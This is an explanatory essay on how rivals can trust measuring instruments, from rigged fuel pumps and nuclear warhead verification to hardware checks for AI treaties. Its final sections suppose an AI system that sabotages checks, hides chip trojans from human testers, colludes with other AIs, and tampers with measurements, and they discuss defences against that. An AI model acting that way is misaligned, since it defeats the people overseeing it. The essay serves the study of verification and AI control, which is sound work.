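All of these designs protect a calculation, which in an instrument starts with a number from the analog-to-digital converter. If a rigged converter supplies 135 when the true count is 255, three trojan-free processors will all display 135. TPAD's parity checks will match, because the circuit that predicts them also starts from 135. A proof will correctly show that the display follows from an input of 135, and testing amplification will split 135 into shares and recombine them. The sensor trojans that Wang and colleagues built act even earlier, while the signal is still a voltage.

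The owner could install three sensors and three converters from different makers and display the middle reading. This would help against a single rigged part, but the calculation for three processors also applies here, including the 5% chance that one party controls all of them. Because analog parts never agree exactly, the meter would have to allow small differences between readings. If it raised an alarm only when readings differed by more than 5%, a rigged sensor could be wrong by almost that much without setting it off. One burst of sound or radio interference could also trigger trojans in all three sensors, because they sit side by side.

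## How do two parties who distrust each other agree on a measuring device?

People often depend on an instrument that belongs to someone with a reason to falsify its readings. A driver pays for the amount of fuel that the station's pump displays. An arms inspector may have to judge a warhead with a detector that the inspected country built or stored. Majority votes and proofs can protect the calculation inside such a device, but a false reading can start anywhere between the sensor and the display.

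### From gamma ray to display

Suppose a radiation meter identifies materials by their gamma rays. When a gamma ray hits the meter's sodium iodide crystal, it produces a flash of light. A photomultiplier, a tube that runs on about 1,000 volts, turns the flash into an electrical pulse. A ray that leaves more energy in the crystal produces a taller pulse. An analog-to-digital converter measures the height of each pulse, and a processor counts how many pulses fall into each range of energy. These counts make up a spectrum, whose peaks show which isotopes are present.

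A trojan could falsify the result at any stage:

| Part | What a trojan could do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| High-voltage supply | Lower the voltage | Every pulse shrinks, so the peaks move to the wrong energies |
| Pulse detector | Ignore some pulses | The source looks weaker |
| Converter | Report wrong heights | One isotope looks like another |
| Processor | Add, drop or move counts | The spectrum can look like anything |
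| Display | Show a fixed result | The measurement makes no difference |

A digital signature doesn't solve this problem, because it shows only which chip signed a reading, not whether the reading is true.

### The fuel pumps that passed inspection

People usually check an instrument by calibrating it, which means measuring a known quantity and comparing the result with its known value. Calibration fails if the instrument can detect the check, or if the known quantity is always the same.

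Officials usually test a fuel pump by pumping fuel into a container of exactly five gallons and comparing that amount with the display, according to NIST. In October 1998 the authorities in Los Angeles arrested four men over pumps that cheated customers of about $1 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Area Gas Pump Survey Shows No Tampering* reported altered computer chips in 140 meters at 12 stations. The pumps delivered less fuel than they displayed, but were accurate at one, five and ten gallons, the amounts inspectors routinely tested. The county's interim head of weights and measures confirmed this in The Christian Science Monitor's *Keeping Tabs on Weights and Measures That Don't Add Up*.

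A pump cannot detect in advance how much fuel a customer will take, so the display presumably ran ahead between the test amounts and returned to the true figure as each one approached. The trick worked without help from station staff and cost each customer only about $1. Inspectors discovered it after tips from drivers, by going undercover and buying irregular amounts. A station owner and his brother pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 1999, according to *A measure of good news?* (2012), an article on the website of Zev Yaroslavsky, a county supervisor.

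### Testing at random

Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, developed a systematic way to check a sensor for tampering by testing it at unpredictable settings. They placed a weak cesium source beside a sodium iodide detector and took 100 readings of 30 seconds each, randomly choosing the amplification, the pulse width and the time on the computer's clock for each reading. They later repeated the series with the same settings and compared each new spectrum with the old one.

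Between the two series, the researchers hid malicious code in the detector's software. It duplicated 10% of the counts whenever the clock showed a time between 2 and 3 p.m., when a treaty inspection was due. A country could use such code to keep a tenth of a weapon's material while the detector showed the full amount. The clock was set to random times between 1 and 4 p.m., so about a third of the 100 readings should have activated the code. An alarm was raised in 38 of them, and in none when the researchers repeated the series on an untampered system. A second piece of code, which pushed the total count toward an expected value, raised an alarm in 70 of 100 readings.

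This method compares an instrument with its own past behavior, so it works best against tampering that happens after the first series. If a foundry built a trojan into the converter, both series would include its effects and might match. Vavrek and colleagues also point out that code triggered only by the spectrum of weapons material would never activate in front of a cesium source. Inspectors could test with uranium or plutonium instead, but these are harder to handle. The method is also less useful for devices that show only a few bits of output, as warhead inspection devices must.

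### What the host and the inspector fear

Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow have concentrated on missiles and bombers, which are easier to count than warheads. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) says that no country has yet tried to confirm under such an agreement that another has dismantled its warheads. If a treaty required dismantling, inspectors would need a way to tell real warheads from dummies. Otherwise, the inspected country could destroy dummies and keep its weapons.

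A gamma spectrum would be good evidence, but it depends on the type, amount and arrangement of the nuclear material, all of which the host wants to keep secret. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) notes a widely held view that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids countries to disclose such details. Since the late 1980s, researchers have therefore worked on information barriers, devices that take the full measurement but show only pass or fail.

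The device has to satisfy both the host and the inspector. The host makes sure that it is safe and leaks nothing, a process called certification. The inspector carries out authentication, which *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) describes as gaining assurance that the device is assembled as designed, works as designed, and has no hidden feature that lets the wrong material pass.

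Satisfying only one party would be fairly simple. The host could build the device, guard it and destroy it afterward, or the inspector could bring a device from home and take it back for examination. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, explain that satisfying both is harder because each party wants to be the last to examine the device in private. If the host goes last, it could add a hidden switch, and if the inspector goes last, it could add a hidden memory or transmitter. Once the device has measured a warhead, the host may never let it leave. Voting among devices from different makers doesn't remove the conflict, because a single leaking device can reveal the secret.

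New START avoided most of this by allowing only simple neutron counts, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Even so, inspectors who used their own equipment had to send it or copies of it to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours partly dismantling the equipment with inspectors present, and stored it between visits. The inspectors mostly checked that the detector responded to a test source, but a detector with a well-designed trojan would also respond.

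### Why earlier devices failed

In the early 2000s, Russian inspectors visited the United States to see a detector confirm that weapon components were real. They could not examine the components and saw only a green light. One inspector said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, according to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*. The Americans had built the machine and controlled the room, so they could have produced a green light whenever they liked.

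Information barriers take one of two approaches. An attribute system checks whether an object has certain agreed properties, such as more than a minimum amount of plutonium. A template system compares the object's spectrum with that of a reference warhead, which the inspector might choose from a deployed missile. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, reviewed the main devices:

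| Device | What it checks | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| AMS/IB (United States) | Six attributes | Five computers, running DOS and Windows |
| NG-AMS (United States) | Attributes | A computer running Windows XP, and a simple 8-bit barrier |
| TRIS (United States) | A template | Two computers in a tamper-proof case, running DOS |
| UK-Norway device | The ratio of two plutonium isotopes | An 8-bit processor with custom software |

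The American attribute systems were the hardest to authenticate because they used several kinds of detector or commercial software, all of which an inspector would have had to examine. Their measurements could take hours, compared with a few minutes for a template system.

TRIS, the Trusted Radiation Identification System, is simpler in principle. Sandia National Laboratories developed it from a system that the Pantex weapons plant has used since 1994 to identify containers of plutonium weapon cores. It reduces a spectrum to 16 numbers. But the template is secret, and TRIS stores it electronically as a single signed block. The host can't show the inspector any part of it, so the inspector has to trust the electronics that hold the template as well as those that take the measurement.

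Starting in 2007, Britain and Norway tried to avoid these problems by designing a device together. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the partners had to work without sharing weapon secrets. They published the circuit diagrams and wrote the analysis software twice, in a high-level language and in assembly code, to see which was easier to authenticate. In 2012 they tested the device on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland.

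In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), Norway and the United Kingdom called their measuring device a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection. The published circuit diagrams don't reveal what is inside the processor, which is a modern commercial chip. The test is also limited because any suitable piece of weapons-grade plutonium would pass, whether or not it came from a warhead.

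The two countries also learned that a sound device isn't enough. In a 2010 exercise, British staff played the host and Norwegians played the inspectors. The host would not describe how it built its warhead containers and gave little information about the building. The inspectors couldn't tell whether something in the room might cause a false reading, so they never settled on an inspection plan. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) points out that a host could, for example, hide radiation sources near the device to upset its calibration.

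### Building copies and choosing at random

MacArthur and colleagues propose a way to avoid the dispute over who gets the last private examination. The two parties design the device together, and neither may include a part the other doesn't fully understand. They then build several identical copies, and the host certifies them all. The inspector picks one copy at random to measure the warhead and takes one or more of the others home. The copy that measures the warhead never leaves the host's site, so it can't carry secrets away, and the copies the inspector takes home have never been near a warhead.

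Suppose the inspector randomly picks one of ten copies to use and four others to take home. If the host rigs two, the chance that a rigged copy measures the warhead and none goes home is 2/10 × 5/9, or about 11%. Rigging any other number would give the host a lower chance. With two rigged, there is also a two-in-three chance that at least one goes to the inspector's laboratory, and a country that cheated in several inspections would probably be caught. Britain accepted a similar arrangement in the 2010 exercise. It supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection, according to a UK government presentation (2012).

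The method can also protect the host from equipment that the inspector supplies. Kowitt and colleagues describe a version in which the inspector brings n copies, the host takes all but two apart, and the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. They give the chance of an undetected malicious substitution as

2 / [n(n − 1)]

For ten copies, the formula gives about a 2% chance that two rigged copies both survive. But if the inspector needs only one rigged copy, perhaps to record a secret, and rigs only one, that copy survives with probability 2/n, or 20%.

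These figures assume that the laboratory can find a trojan in a device it takes apart, and that nobody swaps or alters the chosen copy before the measurement. The inspector has to rely on seals to guard against this, in a building that the host controls. A final test on site would help, but the test source would have to contain kilograms of nuclear material, and MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to imagine how an inspector could put one in the device without the host knowing which source it was. A host with a hidden switch could then leave it off for the test.

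### An inspection device from the 1980s

If the laboratory's examination is the weak point, the parties can make it easier by using a simpler processor. Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. The chip's features are about 8 micrometers across, large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. Enthusiasts have photographed it, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors.

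The researchers added two circuit cards to the computer, one to supply high voltage to the photomultiplier and one to hold the peak of each pulse while a converter measures it. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes, which is short enough for a person to read in full. The design cost about $250. In inspection mode, the device shows only a green or red light (Glaser and Kutt, 2018, *Vintage Verification*).

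Each measurement ends after 262,144 counts, which takes two to three minutes at the 2,000 counts a second that the researchers expect one meter from a warhead. The old processor needs about 50 microseconds to process each pulse, which is fast enough for that rate.

The device calibrates itself during each measurement. Thorium in welding rods around the crystal emits gamma rays of a known energy, and the program finds their peak and adjusts the energy scale to match. It then combines 256 energy channels into 12 wide bins and compares them with the template:

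χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the measured count in bin i and Tᵢ is the count in the template. This chi-squared score is 0 if all 12 bins match exactly. Radioactive decay is random, so a genuine warhead scores about 11 on average.

Suppose the template is exact and spreads the counts equally, so each bin holds 262,144 / 12, or about 21,845. A fake warhead moves 1,000 counts from one bin to another, which is less than 0.4% of the total. Each of the two bins adds 1,000² / 21,845, or about 46, to the score. Together they raise the average score by about 92, from 11 to 103. With a limit of 25, the device would reject only 1% of genuine warheads by chance and would almost always reject the fake.

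The choice of limit therefore matters a great deal. Kütt and Glaser arbitrarily set it at 100 in their demonstration, which would give the fake in the example nearly an even chance of passing. Real warheads of the same type differ slightly in age and manufacture, so even an honest host would have a reason to ask for a high limit.

The researchers tested the device with a cobalt source standing in for the genuine warhead and the same source with a little cesium added standing in for the fake. In 150 measurements of each, the two sets of scores did not overlap. Glaser and colleagues later reported 100 measurements of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball, all of which scored well below a limit of 30. These tests show that a very simple computer is enough for this kind of check, but not that it could resist a determined cheat. Glaser and colleagues accept that a cheat could defeat detectors that only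 record an object's own radiation, and they suggest following up with more thorough measurements of some items.

They also moved the secret template from electronic storage to a punched card. The card holds the 12 bin counts, some arbitrary digits and a checksum, 512 bits in all. At every inspection the device reads the card and displays a hash, a string of digits computed from the card's contents. The inspector can't work out the template from the hash, and the arbitrary digits make it infeasible to guess. But if the host changes the card, the hash changes too. The host can also lay a mask over the card that reveals only certain holes, such as those for the welding rod count, so that the inspector can check the calibration. The inspector still has to trust the device to calculate the hash correctly.

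### How much does age prove?

Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust a processor as old as the 6502. It is simple enough to check, and it is too old for anyone to have rigged it for this purpose, because its designers in the 1970s could not have known that it might one day be used to inspect warheads, or what program it would run.

A chip's age is strong evidence that its original manufacturer didn't build in a trojan to falsify warhead measurements. Such a trojan would have to locate the right numbers in a particular program, and that program didn't exist until decades after the chip. Age doesn't rule out hidden functions in general, since hidden access in card chips went unreported for nearly 17 years.

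However, the argument applies only if the chip really is old. Companies still make the 6502, and its circuit is public, so a host could have a replica made and print an old date on the case. The original chip measures 3.9 by 4.3 millimeters. At the density of the 28-nanometer chip that Puschner and colleagues photographed, a replica of that size would have room for about 25 million standard cells, more than enough for a hidden processor that recognized the inspection program.

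An inspector could expose a crude replica by opening a few chips and looking at them. The chip's simplicity helps more than its age here, because it has only a few thousand transistors, which anyone can compare with the published photographs. The inspector could also buy chips from second-hand dealers of their own choosing, since the current manufacturer estimates that up to ten billion may have been made. Kütt and Glaser planned to study X-ray microscopy and ways of confirming a chip's age directly.

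The converter, an AD1674, and the high-voltage module, from the Italian company CAEN, come from later generations of electronics than the processor. The converter is more worrying because it handles every pulse before the processor does. A trojan there could change the spectrum of a fake warhead to match the template, and the 6502 would report a pass even though it was working correctly. A rigged voltage supply could do less, since the device's own calibration would correct a steady change in pulse height. Kütt and Glaser say it would be straightforward to replace the CAEN module with separate components. The computer's memory chips and stored program also need checking. For this reason, Kowitt and colleagues conclude that vintage computers reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

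### Keeping the secret out of the electronics

An information barrier must record the secret before hiding it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that this makes inspection systems more complex and harder to certify and authenticate. They proposed a measurement that never records the secret, and published calculations for it in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

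The method passes a beam of neutrons through an object and into an array of bubble detectors, which contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The number of neutrons that get through depends on the object. Before the inspection, the host secretly gives each detector a starting bubble count, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total.

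Suppose the agreed total is 5,000. At one position, a genuine warhead lets through 1,800 neutrons, so the host starts that detector at 3,200. At another position it lets through 4,000, so that detector starts at 1,000. After the measurement, both read about 5,000. The inspector sees a uniform result that would look the same for any warhead design, so the host doesn't have to hide it. If a fake let through 2,300 neutrons at the first position, the detector would read 5,500. Random variation is only about 70 either way, so the difference would be obvious.

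A dishonest host might prepare an array to match the fake. To guard against this, the host has to prepare two arrays and present two objects, the reference warhead and the object being tested. The inspector then chooses which array to use with which object. If the host has prepared one array for the fake, the inspector has a 50% chance of pairing it with the reference warhead, which would produce an uneven picture. The chance of cheating successfully five times in a row is one in 32, which Glaser (2015) describes as 95% confidence.

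The method makes certification easier, but the inspector still has reason to doubt the result. In *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, Marleau (2015) points out that the host owns the starting counts, the measurement and the result, and asks how the inspector can know that a relevant measurement took place. For example, a host could start every detector at a count of 5,000 and secretly block the beam. Every picture would then be even, whichever arrays the inspector chose. Marleau suggests finding a way to watch the measurement, or letting the inspector supply an object that ought to fail. If that object also produced an even picture, the inspector would know something was wrong.

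Marleau and two colleagues later looked for a way to let the inspector authenticate the measurement as it happened. Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* quotes Marleau's explanation that the inspector is not allowed access to the detector or its starting counts, and so loses control of too much of the process to trust it.

### A barrier without a computer

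Kowitt and colleagues combined physical secrecy with electronics that are simple enough to inspect. Their device consists of about 500 separate components, such as resistors, capacitors and transistors, each large enough to handle and X-ray. It has no processor, software or analog-to-digital converter.

A generator fires a pulse of neutrons through the object toward a detector two meters away. Slower neutrons have less energy and arrive later, and each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies. Uranium-235, the isotope that makes uranium usable in weapons, strongly absorbs some neutrons that would otherwise arrive about 56 microseconds after the pulse. The circuit counts arrivals between 54 and 58 microseconds, and between 95 and 105 microseconds, where uranium absorbs little. It discards the rest. Dividing the first count rate by the second gives a ratio that falls as the amount of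 uranium-235 rises. The second count also reveals a fake made of a material that absorbs neutrons of all energies.

To keep even this ratio from revealing too much, the host puts a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. The foil stays there for both the reference warhead and the object under test, so the inspector can compare the two but can't tell how much of the absorption comes from the warhead.

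In the researchers' test, highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372 and depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235, gave 0.482. The gap was six times the statistical uncertainty, but this was an easy case because the samples were thin plates at opposite extremes of enrichment. The generator's output was also unstable, and the result uses only data from the two steadier days. The team has not yet tried the device on plutonium or on a fake with the right material in the wrong shape.

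The circuit is much easier to authenticate than a computer. Only 15 components handle the raw pulses, so the host knows where to look for a leak. Most of the parts are common types that either side can buy anywhere. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still rig a component during manufacture or shipping, and they leave the rules for testing components to future negotiations. The parties also set the time windows with an oscilloscope, which they then disconnect, so they would have to agree on that instrument too.

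The examination would also have to extend beyond the circuit board. The study doesn't cover authentication of the detector, the photomultiplier's electronics, the high-voltage supply or the connection to the neutron generator. A host who could rig the detector to drop some of the pulses between 54 and 58 microseconds could make depleted uranium look enriched even if all 500 components worked as designed.

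## What changes if AI systems design and make the instruments?

An arms inspector who distrusts the host's detector can take a copy home and examine it with instruments the host has never touched. That wouldn't help if AI systems designed the detector's chips, ran the factory and also built the inspector's instruments. Research on treaties about AI is a useful place to start because it addresses how rivals could rely on chips that either might have rigged.

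Suppose two countries agree to run safety tests on every large AI model before its release. An inspector would have to learn what thousands of chips in the host country's data centers are computing, without learning the host's secrets. This would require placing monitoring devices inside the data centers. The host fears that these devices will steal its models and data, and the inspector fears that the host will control what they report.

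### Can rivals trust the same chip?

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI chip in a case with a second chip, called a secure processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the secure processor, which can block work that breaks the treaty. If someone breaks into the case, sensors set off a mechanism that wipes the secrets inside and permanently disables the AI chip. Changing the rules requires digital signatures from an agreed number of parties.

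Both countries have to believe that the secure processor contains no trojan. Petrie and colleagues suggest publishing its design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. The makers could also use FPGAs, whose regular structure may make a change easier to spot. Different configurations of an FPGA can do the same job, which makes it hard for a foundry to know which gates to attack. Or they could install three processors from different makers and follow any two that agree, although a single rigged one might still be able to sabotage the AI chip.

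In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) see advantages in monitoring devices that are separate from the AI chips. Some would copy data as it travels between chips, and others would record physical traces such as power use. Companies design AI chips mainly for speed, but they could design a monitor mainly for security. The two countries in an agreement would agree on one simple, open design, oversee its manufacture, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. Separate devices could also work with AI chips already in use, whereas replacing 4 million of those chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

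The paper also covers the case where the chip's designer is a suspect. Inspectors then have to check the design for trojans and confirm that the chip matches it. A chip's built-in program might hide its own tampering, as Thompson's compiler did, so inspectors may have to strip down the memory and read the program under a microscope.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and photographing them one after another is slow. Baker and colleagues suggest using as many chips as there are layers, stripping each chip to a different layer and photographing them all at once. This should work well if the foundry altered the masks, because every chip then has the same trojan. It would work less well if only a few chips had a trojan, since the inspector would find it only by happening to strip one of those chips to an affected layer.

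Random sampling is a strength of this approach because a host might have to rig many devices to hide a large violation. If a host had to rig 100 of 1,000 monitors, an inspector who took apart 44 at random would have more than a 99% chance of picking at least one rigged monitor.

### Can they manage without one?

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya advises researchers to put little effort into chips that both rivals can trust, because a country would never trust a digital device made elsewhere, even after inspecting it. Cankaya cites dopant trojans and the three decades in which nuclear researchers failed to build mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips. Even a device that only reads light from a fiber needs a sophisticated processor to turn the light into bits.

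In Cankaya's system, the only parts that both sides must trust are ones without any logic. The main one is a fiber splitter. A simple splitter consists of glass fibers fused together so that light entering one comes out of two, and either side can check it under a microscope. The system works like this:

1. The inspector's device in the data center reads a copy of the traffic and computes a hash of each slice of it.
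2. The device sends out only the hashes. A splitter gives the host a copy, and the host computes the same hashes independently to make sure that the device is sending nothing else.
3. The host's equipment turns the light into electricity and back again, and can change the timing, which removes any message hidden in the signal. Another splitter lets the inspector's device check that the host has not altered the hashes.
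4. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The host supplies the original data to computers in a sealed room, some trusted by the host and some by the inspector. They repeat the calculation and release a verdict only if they agree.

If 1% of the traffic breaks the rules, an inspector who checks 300 random slices has only about a 5% chance of finding nothing wrong.

This approach could be ready sooner than a shared chip because it uses parts that already exist. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. But the system needs guards and sensors to ensure no data leaves by another route, and it can't find a data center the host has kept secret. A dishonest device could also leak one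 bit each time it deliberately caused a disagreement, so the two sides would have to limit how many faults they accept.

Harack, Trager and colleagues take a middle position in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think rivals could trust an advanced chip only if the rivals built it together, which chip companies would resist to protect trade secrets. Nobody knows how to check tens of billions of transistors without destroying the chip, or how to prove that two chips are identical. However, inspectors can reliably photograph a chip with a single layer and much larger features, though it would be slower.

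These proposals share many features, including simple devices, physical guards and random checks, but differ mainly over whether inspection can ever make someone else's digital chip safe to rely on. The answer depends partly on how much harm one missed chip could do. Harack and colleagues point out that random inspection is useful when cheating requires many altered chips, but not when a single one is enough. The inspector may find a shared chip easier to accept than the host does, because hiding a large training run could take hundreds of rigged monitors, while stealing a model might take only one.

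One rigged chip is also enough to falsify a radiation meter's readings. That favors Cankaya's approach, but a meter's chip can be simple enough to inspect, which favors a shared design. Either way, each country still has its own engineers and laboratories, and usually some factories.

### When the rival is an AI system

Suppose an AI system designs the radiation meter, runs the plant that makes its chips, and builds the microscopes and testers that people use to check those chips. The same AI handles radioactive material, and people want to use the meter to check whether the AI is doing so as agreed. No AI system can do all of this today, and in the *IC-Atlas* tests agents usually failed even to design a whole chip.

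The most obvious difference from a treaty is that people would have no independent factory to turn to. There would also be fewer witnesses, and a plant run by copies of one AI might have nobody to interview. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers and staff interviews among their main ways of catching a cheating government, because large groups of people have trouble keeping a secret.

An AI could also put far more effort into an attack. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use an estimate that today's most capable attackers can devote the equivalent of 1,000 people and up to $1 billion to one operation. They suggest that a future operation might involve 100,000 AIs that match or exceed human experts. AI could strengthen the defense too, but an AI with the wrong goals might sabotage the checks it was meant to run. Scher and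 Thiergart think it is probably futile to design methods now that would withstand superintelligent AI.

Deterrence might be weaker as well. Cankaya assumes that a cheating government wants to avoid discovery, so even a modest chance of being caught may stop it. An AI that people were about to replace might have little to lose. But people can run copies of an AI many times in invented situations and record what it does, which they can't do with a foreign government.

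### Which defenses still work?

The verdicts in this table are inferences from the assumptions behind each defense. They apply to an AI that is skilled but has limits, and that designs and makes everything unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Defense | What it needs | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing RTL, netlist and layout file | A clean original | No, if the AI wrote the original |
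| Formal proof | Complete rules and an honest proof checker | Yes, for the design, if people supply both |
| Trying inputs | Enough time to try them all | Yes, for small circuits without memory |
| Comparing power use or radio emissions | A golden chip | Only if people can confirm that one is clean |
| Imaging a random sample | A clean layout file and an honest microscope | Only if the microscope comes from elsewhere |
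| Accrediting suppliers | Honest staff | No |
| Majority votes | Independent makers | No |
| Split manufacturing | A foundry that doesn't know the design | No |
| Checking an untrusted chip's results | A small trusted chip | Yes, for the calculation, if people make the small chip |

If the AI writes the RTL, equivalence checking can't show that the design is clean, because it only compares one piece of the AI's work with another. People could still write the rules for a simple meter and have the AI prove that its netlist obeys them, as long as people also wrote the proof checker. Someone would then have to show that the chip matches the netlist.

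A microscope is partly a computer, so a rigged one could display the layout file instead of the chip. People could test for this by secretly altering the layout file, as Moos did for the imaging tests in Bochum. A microscope that copied the file would show a perfect match, even though the chip and the altered file differ. But this test would not expose a microscope that imaged the chip correctly and erased only the trojans inserted by the microscope's maker.

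If an AI system made the microscope that people use to confirm that a golden chip is clean, the chip could contain a trojan that the microscope doesn't show. The fingerprint taken from that chip to check others would then include the trojan, and every chip rigged the same way would look normal.

**Independent makers.** Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI has rigged its chips. If it designed all three processors in a meter, the chance that the majority is rigged is also 10%, so voting is no better than using one processor. Buying the processors from three companies may not help, because all three might use the same AI model to design them.

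Different AIs might also cooperate. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from April 2025, the United States and China agree to replace their AI systems with a joint one called Consensus-1, and they build new treaty chips that run only Consensus-1. But neither country's AI has the goals its developers intended, and Consensus-1 is a compromise between the two AIs, which go on to wipe out humanity. In the other ending, an earlier attempt at a deal fails in December 2027 because neither government is convinced that technical mechanisms can guarantee the other's honesty. The scenario illustrates how two suppliers could cooperate while appearing to be rivals, though as fiction it isn't evidence that AIs would do this.

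**A tester as able as the attacker.** When an owner destroys ten of 100 chips and uses one of the rest, a perfect inspection limits the maker's chance of success to 3.7%. If the inspection misses half of the rigged chips at random, the limit rises to about 7%. But the misses may not be random. Suppose half of the trojans the AI could build are invisible to the microscope, and the AI doesn't know which ones. If it puts the same trojan in every chip, it will succeed half the time, however many chips the owner destroys.

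The AI could hide a trojan even better if it had a copy of the microscope, because it could practice until it found one that didn't show up under it. Cankaya describes the same problem for governments, which could secretly test attacks on replicas of the monitoring equipment.

People could ask a second AI to inspect the chips. If it reported a trojan, it could say exactly where to look, and a person could check that spot, but a report of no trojans would give that person no particular spot to check. People could occasionally test it with chips in which they had planted trojans, but an AI might report those trojans and not report others.

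### What could people fall back on?

Five kinds of evidence depend less on the AI, and each has a cost.

A chip from the 1980s can't contain a trojan that a modern AI designed. This is a broader version of Kütt and Glaser's argument for the 6502, and it also applies to microscopes, oscilloscopes and copies of software made before the AI. An old microscope is more useful than an old processor because it could check new chips, while the processor can only do its own job.

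The supply of old hardware cannot grow, and its parts wear out. Anyone who wants to use today's equipment as a reference in the future has to lock it away while they still trust new equipment, then guard it against being swapped. An AI could compromise the equipment through a new circuit board or a software update installed during repairs. Old hardware can also have ordinary faults. Since the 6502 processor's circuit is public, an AI could search for inputs that make a device based on it malfunction.

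Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a device that only collects evidence can be simple enough to inspect physically, with more complicated analysis done elsewhere. Similarly, a simple circuit in a radiation meter could count pulses and print the totals, which people could then analyze by hand or on any computer they chose.

But a simple circuit often depends on complicated parts around it. Cankaya's light receiver needs a processor to produce bits, and a meter that measures pulse heights needs an analog-to-digital converter. Kowitt and colleagues' circuit needs no converter but still relies on a detector that someone has to authenticate. Simplicity also limits what an instrument can measure. A plain counter can measure a source's strength but can't identify its isotopes.

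**Factories run by people.** People could keep an older factory running without AI and use it to make the small trusted chips that check everything else. Such a factory would also have workers present who could see tampering. Automation makes it harder for staff to tamper with wafers, but it becomes a weakness if an AI controls the machines, because fewer people are there to see what the AI does.

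The plant would be expensive to keep open, since a few inspectors would order even fewer chips than the US military does. It would also need replacement tools, chemicals and control computers, perhaps from suppliers that use AI. Its workers could take bribes or make mistakes, and they would need enough practice to keep their skills.

Random selection protects people only if the AI can't predict or influence the choice. Physical dice are a better source of randomness than a computer's random number generator, because a dopant trojan can make the generator's output predictable but can't affect dice.

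Cankaya and colleagues describe an electronic method for two parties who distrust each other. Each party's device commits to a number before learning the other's, and the two numbers together determine the result. Two people could do the same with ten-sided dice to choose among ten meters numbered 0 to 9. Each rolls a die under a cup, then they lift the cups together, add the two numbers and keep only the last digit. If they roll 7 and 8, the sum is 15 and they take meter 5. Every meter is equally likely to be chosen as long as at least one die is fair and neither roll affects the other, because adding the other person's number to a fair roll only changes which roll leads to which meter.

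People could also roll dice to choose when to test a meter and which source to use. But rolling dice can't help if all ten meters contain the same trojan. Somebody also has to watch the chosen meter until it takes the measurement.

People could measure the same quantity using several different physical principles, so that the AI would have to falsify all the measurements consistently. Harack and colleagues suggest adding sensors for power, heat, sound and radio emissions to data centers. Each additional data stream makes tampering harder, because any one of them might reveal it.

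For example, nearly all the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat. If it draws 10 megawatts and water carries all the heat away at 100 kilograms a second, the temperature rise is

ΔT = 10,000,000 / (100 × 4,186) ≈ 24 °C

where 4,186 is the number of joules needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree. If a rigged electricity meter showed 8 megawatts, the water should warm by only 19 °C. A person with two glass thermometers and a mechanical flow gauge could notice the difference. For radiation, people could use photographic film, which darkens when exposed, or the bubble detectors from the zero-knowledge warhead method.

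If people accepted differences of up to 5% between the instruments, the AI could hide half a megawatt in this example. Simple instruments also tend to measure totals, so the water can show how much power the chips use but not what they are computing, and film can show how much radiation arrived but not exactly what emitted it. If the AI temporarily moved its radioactive material away, all the instruments would correctly show a low reading.

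AI researchers have studied a software version of this problem, which they call measurement tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, introduces four text datasets. In each, several measurements can indicate success either because a task succeeded or because something interfered with all of them. In one dataset, the measurements come from sensors that report whether a diamond is still in its vault.

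The researchers trained detectors on a language model that could predict the measurements, starting from examples known to be free of tampering. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most of the collections but fell short of the best possible score. The group later described the task as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization, which means training a capable model under a weaker supervisor in the hope that it learns more than the supervisor could teach. The 2023 experiments used models much weaker than today's and no physical instruments. They suggest that an AI's internal activity could help reveal a false reading, if people can record that activity with equipment the AI hasn't rigged.
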